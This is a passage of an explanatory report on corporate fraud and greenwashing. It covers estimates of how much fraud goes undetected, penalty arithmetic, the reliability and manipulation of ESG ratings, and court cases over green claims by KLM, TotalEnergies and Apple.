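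The evidence on rewards comes from comparing different kinds of fraud, so it is weaker than a randomized experiment like the one in Gujarat. Frauds against the government may also be easier or harder for employees to notice than other frauds.

### Estimating the frauds nobody finds

These shares all leave out the frauds that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of an accounting firm to estimate how common they are.

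Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices were looking too. None of the clients could have prepared for this scrutiny when deciding whether to commit fraud.

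Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the normal detection rate and *s* the detection rate under extra scrutiny. If fraud was equally common in both groups, then:

exposed fraud at other companies / exposed fraud at former Andersen clients = *fd* / *fs* = *d* / *s*

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out. If extra scrutiny exposed everything, *s* is 1 and the ratio equals the normal detection rate.

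Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 companies, and 100 companies in each group commit fraud. If extra scrutiny exposes all 100 in one group and normal scrutiny exposes 33 in the other, the ratio is 0.33, which is the true detection rate under normal scrutiny. If extra scrutiny exposes only 60 and normal scrutiny exposes 20, the ratio is still 0.33, but the true detection rate is 20 percent. Because extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, the ratio is an upper bound on the true rate.

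Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One of their measures was restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. They excluded corrections of clerical errors. The published results imply restatements at about 51 of the former Andersen clients, or 14.4 percent, and at 117 of the others, or 4.9 percent. The rate at the other companies was therefore 0.34 times the rate at the former Andersen clients.

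| Measure of misconduct | Estimated detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 0.34 |
| Investor lawsuits over securities fraud | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 0.52 |

The best estimate, which combines the first two measures, is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Dyck and colleagues trust these measures more because new auditors were likely to catch accounting problems but less likely to discover other causes of investor lawsuits, such as price fixing. The SEC had little incentive to pursue cases involving an auditor that no longer existed.

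Andersen's clients do not appear to have been unusually dishonest. They were no more likely than other companies to show signs of fraud on any of eight measures for 1998 to 2000, before the scandal. The researchers repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, and found no clear difference between the groups. That result also makes it less likely that the scrutiny merely brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway.

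A harder problem is that restatements don't always involve fraud. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting a judgment call that another auditor would have accepted. If many of the extra restatements were of this kind, the true detection rate for fraud could be higher than 0.33, so that figure would no longer be an upper bound. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "fraud" loosely and can't establish intent, since the alleged frauds they study ended in settlements.

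If the estimate is right, fraud is common. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. If only a third of frauds become known, this suggests that about 10 percent were committing it in all. By the same estimate, if employees reveal 19 percent of known frauds, they reveal roughly 6 percent of all frauds.

### Does the estimate apply to greenwashing?

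The one-in-three figure is about financial misreporting, and none of its four measures isolates greenwashing. Greenwashing figures are usually counts of cases. For example, ASIC made 47 greenwashing interventions in the 15 months to June 2024, according to the Australian consumer group CHOICE. Calculating a detection rate from that count would require an estimate of how many false claims ASIC missed.

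The Andersen method could work for greenwashing if a firm that checks sustainability reports collapsed in a scandal and its clients had to hire new checkers. Researchers could then compare how many false claims came to light at those clients and at similar companies. The comparison would be reliable only if the clients had not expected the scrutiny, because otherwise the worst of them might have cleaned up their reports first.

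Greenwashing may have a lower detection rate than financial fraud. Public companies must have their accounts audited under detailed rules, and American lawyers look for misstatements whenever a large company's share price drops sharply. Many green claims get no comparable scrutiny, and some are too vague to prove false. But a claim about a fund's holdings may be easier to check than a complicated set of accounts, so the detection rate probably varies a lot between types of claim.

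### How large a penalty has to be

With a chance of detection *p* and a penalty *L*, the rule from the filter example is that a false report doesn't pay when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, *G*:

*pL* > *G*, or *L* > *G* / *p*

If one fraud in three is detected, the penalty must exceed three times the gain to deter fraud. For financial fraud, the confidence interval for this multiple is 2.2 to 4.1. If only one false report in 20 is detected, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain. These figures assume that detection always leads to the penalty.

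DWS's two fines, about €43 million together, would therefore deter a gain of up to roughly €14 million if the chance of detection were one in three. If a hypothetical firm's green advertising attracted an extra €1 billion from clients who pay 0.5 percent a year in fees, the firm would earn €15 million in three years, slightly more than the fines would deter. A fall in the share price can make the total loss much larger. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that exposed frauds cost companies 25 percent of their market value.

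Vanguard's penalty looks much stronger by this standard. It was more than 12 times the bond fund's revenue from 2018 to 2020, which was about A$1.03 million. If revenue were the whole gain, the penalty would be a sufficient deterrent even at a detection rate of 8 percent. But revenue is a poor measure of the gain, because the fund lost money every year and O'Bryan accepted that the false claims also improved Vanguard's reputation as a provider of ESG funds, a benefit nobody could quantify.

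Australian law comes close to including this condition in its penalties. Since 2019, one way to calculate the maximum penalty for a company has been to triple the benefit it gained, which is the break-even point at a detection rate of one in three. A court can use this calculation only if it can determine the benefit, and in Vanguard's case it couldn't. The law also has two other calculations, one based on a fixed amount and one on the company's turnover, and the highest result is the maximum. Because each of the thousands of views of Vanguard's false claims was a separate breach, the theoretical maximum was billions of dollars, which didn't help the court choose a penalty.

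The discount for cooperation alone makes it worthwhile for a company to report its own false claim only if the chance of detection is above 75 percent. A company that reports itself pays 75 percent of the normal penalty, while one that keeps quiet risks paying all of it. If the chance of detection is one in three, keeping quiet has an expected cost of only 33 percent of the penalty. Vanguard may have had other reasons to report itself, including a law that requires financial firms to tell ASIC about certain breaches. ASIC enforces that duty, and in 2026 Button, another Federal Court judge, ruled on its case against the pension provider Mercer Super for failing to report breaches on time.

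Insurance can weaken a penalty too. Active Super's policy covered up to A$20 million, so its trustee had to pay only the first A$200,000 of the claim and the tax on the payout. The fund argued that any penalty above A$2.456 million would push some of that tax onto members' retirement savings. O'Callaghan refused to cap the penalty there because that would remove its sting. By the fund's figures, the A$10.5 million penalty would cost members about A$2.4 million, out of A$14.7 billion in savings.

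### The American retreat and the Australian penalties

The SEC's 2023 fine against DWS was at the time its largest against an investment adviser over ESG. The agency disbanded its climate and ESG task force in 2024, and in March 2025 it voted to stop defending its climate disclosure rule in court. By the time of the German fine a week later, ESG lawsuits in the United States were most likely to come from anti-ESG activists or Republican state attorneys general, according to The D&O Diary. Many companies had responded by saying less about ESG.

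The SEC revealed only 6 percent of the frauds in the study of who blows the whistle, so its retreat may have little direct effect on how many false claims come to light. It probably has a larger effect on whether those claims are investigated and penalized once someone reports them. Fixler's allegations led to penalties because authorities investigated them. An employee who expects no investigation has less reason to take the same risk, and can't expect a reward if rewards depend on a penalty.

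A company can avoid making false green claims by making none, but outsiders then have less to compare with its conduct.

Australia kept imposing penalties for greenwashing. Mercer Super paid A$11.3 million (ASIC, 2024), and the combined penalties for Mercer, Vanguard and Active Super reached A$34.7 million by March 2025. ASIC said in *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025) that it would continue to target greenwashing.

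In the Active Super case, ASIC argued that greenwashing penalties should be set toward the higher end of the scale because investors increasingly care about ESG. The fund argued for a smaller penalty, saying ASIC's earlier cases had already deterred other firms. O'Callaghan accepted neither argument and treated the false claims as he would any other serious misrepresentation.

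## What ESG ratings agencies saw and missed

Active Super bought its company data from MSCI, which also publishes ESG ratings. A rating gives each company a single grade or number, so an investor can compare thousands of companies without reading their reports. In a survey that Tayan cites in *ESG Ratings*, 88 percent of investment professionals used ratings from outside agencies. But ratings are based largely on what companies disclose, so a false self-report can lead to a misleading rating.

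### How an agency builds a rating

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, describe the method that Sustainalytics, a leading agency, used until October 2019. It had 163 criteria and applied about 63 of them to a typical company. Some measured preparedness, such as whether the company had a formal environmental policy. Others measured disclosure, such as whether it took part in the Carbon Disclosure Project, or performance, such as its carbon intensity. The agency then took these steps:

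1. It gave the company a raw score from 0 to 100 on each criterion.
2. It gave each criterion a weight, and the weights added up to 100 percent.
3. It multiplied each raw score *s* by its weight *w* and added up the results: *R* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.
4. It sent a draft to the company for comment before publishing the rating.

Suppose an agency uses only three criteria. A company scores 100 for having an environmental policy, 50 for how fully it reports its emissions and 20 for the emissions themselves. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, its rating is 50 + 15 + 4 = 69. If the agency swaps the first and last weights, the rating is 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, although the company has done nothing different.

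Sustainalytics's raw scores were on a 100-point scale but took only 17 different values, most often 0 and 100, because many criteria were yes-or-no questions.

Agencies also have to decide how to score a company that publishes no figure. MSCI appears to assume that the company matches its industry's average, according to Tayan, while FTSE Russell assumes the worst. Under the first rule, a company with a poor safety record gets a better score by not disclosing it. The second rule removes that advantage but penalizes small companies that can't afford to collect the figures. EPA takes a similar approach when it fills gaps in power plants' data with high readings.

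Few agencies could check much of this on site. According to Tayan, Sustainalytics had 200 analysts for over 13,000 companies, or about 65 per analyst.

### Why the agencies disagree

Credit rating agencies usually agree about a borrower. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki put the correlation between their ratings at close to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, compared ESG ratings and found correlations between 0.14 and 0.65, depending on the pair of agencies.

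In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) sorted six agencies' criteria into common categories to find out why the ratings differed.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Hypothetical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges worker safety by injuries, another by the safety policy |
| Scope | 38% | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it |
| Weights | 6% | Both count lobbying, but one gives it twice the weight |

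Differences in the agencies' weights explain very little of their disagreement, and an investor could correct for them with a spreadsheet. Differences in measurement are harder to fix, and they matter more for detecting greenwashing, because a company can improve its safety policy without preventing any injuries.

Analysts' general impressions of a company also affect its ratings, which *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025) calls a halo effect. Berg expects rating agencies to keep disagreeing because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. A credit rating is easier to test, since the borrower eventually repays the debt or doesn't. More disclosure may not reduce the disagreement. Tayan cites research in which agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, probably because there was more to interpret.

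Disagreement among agencies makes it harder for a company to tailor its conduct to all their criteria. But the company can still advertise its most favorable rating, and there are at least 160 providers worldwide.

### Ratings before scandals

On September 11, 2015, a week before EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, the agency RobecoSAM ranked the company the most sustainable carmaker in the world. Utz (2019), in *Corporate scandals and the reliability of ESG assessments*, reports that another agency, Asset4, also rated Volkswagen above average overall. But Asset4 gave it 0.17 out of 100 for 2014 on one component, controversies over fraud. Utz considers this a clear sign of risk, though investors could not have known from the score to examine the engines.

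Utz studied 67 corporate scandals from 2004 to 2014. Asset4 scored companies in areas such as human rights, and each area score included a controversy score that fell when the press reported wrongdoing. The average company scored about 50.

| Type of scandal | Scandals | Area score, year before | Controversy score, year before | Controversy score, scandal year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribery, corruption and fraud | 35 | 71 | 26 | 10 |
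| Human rights | 18 | 87 | 46 | 20 |
| Pollution | 9 | 80 | 32 | 13 |
| Products | 5 | 70 | 13 | Under 1 |

Before the scandals, the area scores were well above average, even though the controversy scores were below average. Companies about to face a human rights scandal had an average human rights score of 87. Combining the components had hidden the low controversy scores. The broadest scores, for overall environmental and social performance, ranged from 72 to 91 and showed no clear fall even in the year the scandal broke.

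Company size may explain part of this. Large companies tend to get higher ratings, and the companies in Utz's sample had an average market value of at least $62 billion for every type of scandal.

The low controversy scores are also less useful as a warning than they look, because every company in Utz's sample had a scandal, so the data can't show how many companies had low scores and no scandal. If 1,000 companies had low scores and 20 of them had a scandal the next year, the scores would have predicted all 20 scandals, but an investor who treated every low score as a warning would have been wrong 98 percent of the time.

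### Past ratings that changed later

A rating can also appear to have predicted a scandal because the agency revised it afterwards. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared two copies of the historical scores from Refinitiv (formerly Asset4), downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. According to Liang (2021), in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*, 87 percent of the scores were lower in the 2020 copy, and Refinitiv often made such changes without announcing them. The median score was 18 percent lower.

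Companies with higher scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original data. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten data would therefore have found a profitable pattern that was missing from the scores investors had at the time.

A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* Refinitiv also had a good reason to revise old data, because it changed its method in 2020 and applying one method to every year makes the years comparable. But Berg and his coauthors found that the rewriting was ongoing, so that single change could not explain all of it.

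This affects how much weight Volkswagen's score of 0.17 deserves, since it came from the same database. Nothing suggests that Asset4 changed the score after the scandal, but only a copy of the data saved before September 2015 could prove that investors had the warning in time.

### Violations and later bad news

Another way to test ratings is to compare them with government penalties. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, whose work Tayan summarizes, studied 147 American funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018. They compared the companies in these funds with those in 2,428 other funds from the same managers, so that differences in how careful managers were would not distort the result.

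In a given year, the funds had an average of 37 percent of their money in companies with a labor violation, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher for the ESG funds. Environmental violations were not clearly more common among the ESG funds' holdings, but the penalties for them were higher. Consumer protection violations were about 2 percentage points less common.

Yet the companies in the ESG funds had higher ESG scores. The scores rose with how much a company disclosed, but not with how well it obeyed the law. The funds also favored companies that published their carbon emissions, but those companies' direct emissions were no lower, and their indirect emissions were higher.

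Size could again explain some of this, because a large employer has more workplaces where something can go wrong and more staff to write sustainability reports. But investors who bought these funds to support well-behaved companies probably did not get what they expected.

The evidence on whether ESG ratings predict later bad news is mixed. *Managing corporate controversies*, an analysis by the asset manager Schroders, found that better-rated companies were slightly more likely to have a controversy. Ratings fell by about one notch in the months after a controversy became public. An agency that lowers its ratings after the news is out will seem well informed to anyone who looks only at its current ratings.

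Rosado Monge's undergraduate thesis at Fordham University, *Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other?* (2026), found the opposite. American companies with higher ratings later had fewer bad-news events. Companies with more recorded violations later had more such events, even after accounting for the rating. Those with a high rating and a growing list of violations were especially likely to run into trouble.

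The two studies also disagree about whether past misconduct helps predict future misconduct. Schroders found no meaningful link between the number of past controversies and the chance of another. One possible reason is that a controversy depends on press attention, while a regulator can record a violation that no journalist notices.

Some of the conflict over ratings may come from using different agencies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a study in which the consensus of several agencies predicted ESG news, while a single agency's rating often didn't, particularly where the agencies disagreed. Averaging ratings would help if the agencies make different mistakes, but not if they all believed the same false report.

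A sensible investor would therefore look at several ratings and at the public violation records. But all these studies count only misconduct that came to light, so they can't show how well ratings identify misconduct that stayed hidden.

### What the agencies claim to measure

Most ESG ratings agencies measure how far environmental and social problems could hurt a company's finances. Sustainalytics, for example, says it measures how much of a company's "economic value is at risk". Many people assume that the ratings measure the harm or good a company does to the world, but it would be unfair to blame these agencies for failing at that when they never tried to do it.

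On that definition, the labor violations are a weak criticism. The median penalty was below $20,000, which hardly matters to a large company's shareholders, however much the violations matter to its workers. Volkswagen is a much stronger criticism, because an agency that claims to measure financial risk should want to catch such an expensive scandal. But the regulators who tested the cars had also missed the software for years, even with far better access to the engines.

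The agencies deserve more blame for how they sell their ratings. Bloomberg Businessweek found virtually no connection between MSCI's "better world" marketing and its rating method. When asked whether ordinary investors realized that the ratings measure risk to the company, MSCI's chief executive answered, "No, they for sure don't understand that". Fund managers who use the ratings have less excuse for misunderstanding them than their customers do, since they can read the methodology.

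Some agencies also have conflicts of interest like those of the auditors in Gujarat. ISS, for instance, rates companies and sells advice on improving their ratings. Tayan cites a study in which companies under the same ownership as an agency got higher ratings from that agency than from independent ones.

### Scores that rose in the same month

An organization that wants a better rating can improve its conduct, or it can find out which criteria carry the most weight and work on its scores for those. Cornaggia and Cornaggia looked for evidence of the second response. They followed 300 companies that Sustainalytics rated every month from August 2009 to September 2019, and tested whether a company's raw score on a criterion changed when the agency gave that criterion more weight.

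The average raw score rose from 46.2 to 47.2 in the same month that the average weight rose from 1.54 to 1.98 percent. One extra percentage point of weight went with a raw score 0.9 points higher, after controlling for each company's usual score on the criterion, its overall performance that month and the general trend on the criterion.

That is a small change. If a criterion has only two scores, 0 and 100, a one-point rise in the average means one more company in a hundred passed. But the timing is odd, since few companies can cut their emissions within weeks of learning that an agency cares more about emissions.

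The effect was largest for preparedness criteria, many of which a company can meet by writing a policy. Such a policy needn't contain anything false, so it is closer to the selective truth in General Electric's advertising than to a fabricated figure. An auditor who asked for proof would receive a genuine document. Scorecards of AI companies that give credit for published policies could have the same weakness.

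The scores did not fall when a weight fell. This also fits the paperwork explanation, because a company has no reason to withdraw a policy it has already written.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia considered four explanations. The most favorable to the companies is that they really improved, only faster than expected. To test this, the researchers isolated the part of each score that moved with the weight and checked whether it predicted better conduct. That part did not predict fewer incidents over the next year in RepRisk, a database of bad news about companies. It also had almost no relationship with the toxic chemicals that companies released or handled over the next two years. The clearest exceptions were reductions of at most 0.005 standard deviations in chemicals treated or transferred off-site.

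These tests are not decisive. Scandals are rare, and a one-point rise in a score might reflect real work yet be too small to have a visible effect on them. Companies also report the chemical figures to the EPA themselves. But if the higher scores had reflected a substantial change in conduct, some sign of it should have appeared.

Sustainalytics might instead have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. That would explain why scores became more volatile when weights rose. The researchers object that a new method should lower scores as often as it raises them, but scores mostly rose. That objection is weaker if an agency gives a zero when it finds no policy. Analysts who searched harder on a criterion that had become important would then find policies they had missed, and scores would rise even if the companies had changed nothing.

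On average, the criteria the agency dropped had higher scores than the ones it added. Criteria averaged 61.5 in the month the agency dropped them, while new criteria started at 47.6. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the agency had been trying to please the companies by choosing criteria on which they already did well.

The researchers' preferred explanation is "ratings management", in which companies use the draft rating to argue for a better score. Sustainalytics invites comments, and its head of ESG research has written that some people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". He added that new information doesn't always change the rating. The effect was also generally stronger among companies with more ESG funds as shareholders or more of their sales in Europe, where customers and investors care more about ESG. European regulation could also explain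 the link with European sales.

Ratings management fits the evidence best overall, but the data contain only weights and scores, not what companies told the agency. A company that corrects a mistake in its draft would look the same in these data as one that talks its way to a better score.

Bloomberg Businessweek reviewed 155 upgrades to MSCI's ESG ratings and concluded that as many as half of the companies were upgraded only because MSCI had changed its method.

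### Costly and cheap signals

If companies can get a better score with paperwork, investors need evidence that is harder or more expensive for a badly behaved company to produce than for a well-behaved one. This is the central idea of signaling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain how employers judge job applicants.

Suppose a green reputation is worth $5 million to a company. Switching to renewable energy costs $2 million at a modern factory and $8 million at an old, dirty one. Only the modern factory's owner will switch, so investors who see a switch can infer that the factory is modern. A climate pledge costs each owner $50,000, so both will make it, and investors learn nothing from it.

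Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki tested this idea on their 200 European companies. They put disclosure scores and emissions performance on a common scale within each industry, then subtracted one from the other:

gap = *Z*(talk) − *Z*(conduct)

A positive gap means that a company's disclosure was better than its performance, compared with its industry. The researchers first measured disclosure with a score from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), then repeated the analysis with an environmental rating from LSEG, which now owns Refinitiv. The two versions of the gap had a correlation of only 0.54, although both used the same companies and emissions.

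| Company characteristic | Change in gap, CDP score | Change in gap, LSEG rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More renewable energy | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| More environmental investment | −0.22 | −0.12 (unclear) |
| Member of a flagship stock index | +0.78 | +0.02 (unclear) |
| Endorsed a climate disclosure framework | +0.86 | +0.93 |

A journalist using the CDP score could have accused the biggest companies of greenwashing, but one using the LSEG rating would have found no pattern.

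The more consistent result for renewable energy fits the theory that costly signals are more reliable. Endorsing a disclosure framework costs little, and endorsement was associated with a wider gap under both measures. That estimate is shaky, though, because only 19 of the 200 companies had not endorsed the framework.

The renewable-energy result might survive the change of talk score for a simpler reason. The researchers measured conduct by the emissions from a company's own sites and from the energy it bought. Buying renewable electricity can directly lower the emissions from bought energy, which improves measured conduct and almost automatically narrows the gap between talk and conduct, whichever talk score is used. The result still supports looking at what a company spends its money on, but it is weaker evidence that companies with more renewable energy are more honest.

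### New rules for ratings agencies

Credit rating agencies in the United States follow rules on conflicts of interest, while ESG agencies long worked with little oversight. In 2024 the EU adopted a regulation, due to apply from July 2026, that requires ESG rating providers based there to seek authorization and explain their methods.

Britain is moving more slowly. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published final rules on November 3, 2026. Ratings providers can apply for authorization from June 24, 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation* (2026). They will need it to operate in the UK from June 29, 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026). The FCA has since set out the fees they will pay, according to BusinessGreen's *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings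 providers* (2026).

The British rules aim to make ratings more transparent, reliable and comparable, according to Asset Servicing Times' *New FCA rules bring ESG rating providers into UK regulation*. Transparency should help investors who don't realize that a rating measures financial risk. It could also help companies raise their scores, because they could use the published criteria and weights to decide which policies to write.

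Forcing the agencies to agree would probably make this worse. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure and encourage companies to manipulate it. They would rather the agencies keep experimenting, and they argue that the existing scores, though noisy, contain some useful information.

A narrower rule would require agencies to keep dated copies of every draft rating, the company's comments and the published version. Researchers could then see which scores rose after a company objected and what evidence it had offered. They could also check whether a warning entered the data before or after a scandal.

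## Green advertising claims in court and under automated screening

An ESG rating combines dozens of scores, and few investors see the evidence behind them. An advertisement is easier to examine because anyone can read it and work out what would have to be true for its wording to be fair. Courts have recently done this with claims by an airline, an oil company and Apple. The difficulty depended mainly on what each claim referred to.

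### KLM's "big step"

In a 2023 radio ad, the Dutch airline KLM told Danish listeners that it was taking "a big step" toward traveling a little more sustainably. It said all its tickets now included "en del" (roughly "a fair amount of") sustainable aviation fuel. The actual share was 1 percent. This fuel has a smaller carbon footprint than ordinary jet fuel, but even if it had none, a 1 percent share would cut a flight's footprint by only about 1 percent.

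Lars Køhler, a climate adviser and entrepreneur, heard the KLM ad and spent days checking it, according to *KLM i dansk retssal* (Østergaard, 2026). He then complained to Denmark's Consumer Ombudsman, who enforces marketing law. Danish law requires a company to be able to document a claim that its product is less harmful to the environment than others, according to doi.dk. The ombudsman found no basis for either "a big step" or "en del" and reported KLM to the police in January 2025.

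Such cases rarely reach a Danish court because companies usually pay. BMW paid 3 million kroner for calling itself the world's most sustainable carmaker. KLM pleaded not guilty and said the ad was accurate. It had just doubled its share of sustainable fuel from 0.5 to 1 percent, and it was using 16 percent of the world's production but only 3 percent of all jet fuel. Its lawyer, a former Consumer Ombudsman who had issued the office's first guidance on green claims, argued that airlines must be able to explain such measures if customers are to pay for them.

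On July 9, 2026, the Copenhagen City Court fined KLM 3 million kroner (about €401,000) for a misleading ad. The court asked what an average consumer would understand and found that the ad suggested a larger climate benefit than passengers got, according to La Télé's *KLM condamnée à une amende pour publicité trompeuse sur 1% de SAF* (2026). It also considered the ad as a whole and in light of aviation's overall effect on the climate, according to Peters & Peters' *Danish court fines KLM for greenwashing* (2026). That test didn't require the court to decide whether KLM was ahead of other airlines. KLM had not said whether it would appeal when B.T.'s *KLM får millionbøde i sag om reklamer om bæredygtighed* (2026) reported the verdict.

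The exact wording matters here. NL Times' *Danish court finds KLM guilty of greenwashing; Airline hit with €401,000 fine* (2026) translates "en del" as "a larger share", which would have been literally true because the share had doubled. "A fair amount" is much harder to defend when the share is 1 percent.

### What TotalEnergies left out

The French oil company TotalEnergies said on its website that it aimed to be "carbon neutral by 2050, together with society", and referred to the Paris climate agreement. It was also expanding oil and gas production. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth France, Greenpeace France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued. In October 2025 a Paris court ruled that the company had misled consumers, according to *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (Hernandez, 2025).

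The court compared TotalEnergies' claims with the company's strategy and with public reports on how fast emissions must fall. It gave particular weight to the International Energy Agency's recommendation to stop developing new oil and gas fields. TotalEnergies had led consumers to believe that buying its products supported an economy in line with the Paris goals, because it mentioned the Paris agreement but not its oil and gas expansion. The advertising was selectively true, like General Electric's, and the campaigners could expose it without an insider or a measuring instrument.

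The court declined to decide whether TotalEnergies' 2050 scenario was realistic or whether its claims about emissions from natural gas and biofuels were misleading, so the ruling doesn't show that the company will miss its target.

TotalEnergies had to remove three statements and link to the judgment for 180 days, or pay up to €20,000 a day. It also owed the three groups €39,000 in damages and legal fees. That is trivial for a large oil company, so any deterrent must come mostly from the publicity. The company said the ruling concerned general mentions of its ambitions on its website, not its advertising campaigns for gas and electricity.

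### Apple's watch in Frankfurt and California

Apple advertised the Apple Watch in Germany as its "first CO2-neutral product". It had canceled out part of the watches' footprint with carbon offsets from a eucalyptus plantation in Paraguay. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, complained, and on August 26, 2025, a Frankfurt court barred the claim.

The leases on 75 percent of the project's leased land expire in 2029 with no guaranteed extension, according to MLex's *Apple cannot advertise its watches as CO2 neutral, German court rules* (2025). The judge found that most consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored until 2050, according to Trellis' *Apple loses court case over ‘CO2 neutral’ watch claim* (2025). The court based its decision on the leases, so it could bar the claim without measuring how much carbon the trees had absorbed.

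Nine American buyers were less successful when they argued that the watches were not carbon neutral and that Apple had falsely claimed its corporate emissions had been carbon neutral since 2020. Judge Noël Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their case on February 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

The buyers argued, among other things, that Apple had bought too few credits. Apple had used 70,300 credits for the watches, each worth one metric ton. The buyers estimated emissions of 8.1 kg per watch, so the credits would cover about 8.7 million watches. They estimated sales of the carbon-neutral models at 10.2 million by assuming that these made up 30 percent of the 34 million watches they believed Apple had sold. If the share was 25 percent, Apple had enough credits. Apple doesn't publish the sales figures needed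 to check this, and Wise rejected the buyers' estimate as unsupported.

The buyers mainly argued that the credits themselves were inflated. Their lawyers had spent months comparing public satellite data with the credits from four forestry projects. Wise objected that no scientist had done or endorsed the analysis, whereas Verra, the nonprofit that certified the projects, used methods open to audit and public comment. The Environmental Defense Fund, which launched MethaneSAT, argued on Apple's side.

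Wise made no finding on whether the credits were accurate, so the ruling doesn't show that the watches were carbon neutral. She said stronger evidence could allow such a case to proceed, such as testimony from a whistleblower or scientists' findings that the company's claim was false. The buyers could have amended their complaint but asked for final judgment instead, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Dib v. Apple Inc*.

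The Frankfurt judges asked whether Apple could back up its claim for as long as consumers would expect, while Wise asked whether the buyers had plausible grounds for calling it false. If neither side has good evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses.

*Stop in the name of law* (2026), by Carbon Market Watch, a group that campaigns against offsetting, criticizes Wise for this. It points out that US guidelines require advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for green claims, and that Wise applied this standard to the people challenging one. Her approach has some merit, since otherwise anyone with a satellite map could force a company into an expensive lawsuit. But Apple had the sales figures and far more money to spend on scientists, so the burden fell on the side less able to meet it.

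### The part of an offset nobody can observe

Even unlimited access to Apple's records would not have fully settled whether the credits were real. A credit is supposed to represent the difference between the emissions that would have occurred without a project and those that did:

credits = *B* − *A*

People can measure the actual emissions, *A*, but can only estimate the baseline, *B*, which is what emissions would have been without the project. A project that would have gone ahead without the money from credits fails a requirement called additionality.

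Suppose a forest owner predicts that loggers will clear 1,000 hectares, sells credits to fund patrols, and loses only 200. The owner can claim credits for 800 hectares. But if the loggers would have cleared only 300 without the patrols, the project saved 100 hectares, and seven out of eight credits are worthless. Satellite images would confirm the loss of 200 hectares, and an auditor who visited would find the other 800 hectares standing. The owner earns more by predicting more clearing, and a buyer who wants cheap credits has little reason to object.

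The American buyers made such allegations about two of Apple's projects. They said that the land in Kenya had been protected from deforestation since 1983, and that the land in China was "already heavily forested" before the planting.

Researchers can estimate a baseline by comparing projects with similar places that had none, much as Duflo and colleagues compared two groups of plants in Gujarat. Probst and colleagues (2024) combined such studies in a *Nature Communications* review of 2,346 projects, which had received about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimated that less than 16 percent of those credits represented real emission cuts. The figure was 68 percent for projects that destroyed the industrial gas HFC-23, 25 percent for avoided deforestation and 11 percent for cleaner cookstoves. They found no clear reduction for wind power. Other types of project might do better or worse.

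These averages are strong evidence that a typical credit should not be counted as a ton of carbon, but weaker evidence against a particular company, whose credits may come from a good forest project in a category that does badly on average. According to Wise, claiming that the entire offset industry is fraudulent would not be enough, so a plaintiff needs a study of the specific projects.

Trees can also burn or be logged after a company has used the credits. Certifiers insure against this with a buffer pool, in which each project deposits some of its credits to cover losses at any project in the pool. Apple relied on this safeguard in the Frankfurt case, but the court held that such pools can't guarantee permanent storage. Carbon Market Watch cites studies from 2022 and 2025 which found that the risks are underestimated and the pools hold too few credits.

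Some offset claims can be shown to be wrong with simple arithmetic, without a baseline. FIFA called the 2022 World Cup in Qatar carbon neutral, but Carbon Market Watch found that FIFA had bought credits to cover less than a third of the emissions it had itself estimated for the tournament.

### Who brings these cases

| Claim | Who complained | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KLM's "big step", Denmark | A listener, then the ombudsman | Fine |
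| KLM's "Fly Responsibly" campaign, Netherlands | Campaign groups | Court found 15 of 19 ads misleading |
| TotalEnergies, France | Three campaign groups | Court ordered statements removed |
| Apple Watch, Germany | Campaign group | Court barred the claim |
| Apple Watch, United States | Nine buyers | Judge dismissed the case |
| Shell's "drive carbon-neutral", Britain | 17 individuals | Advertising regulator ruled it misleading |
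| Green claims by 17 airlines, EU | Consumer groups | 21 airlines agreed to change their claims |

Outsiders, mostly campaigners and consumers, started all of these cases. They could do so because the company had published the claim and enough other information was public to challenge it. They would be much less likely to notice a false claim in a supplier contract or a filing that few people read. They also have good reason to choose famous companies, so small firms' advertising probably gets less scrutiny.

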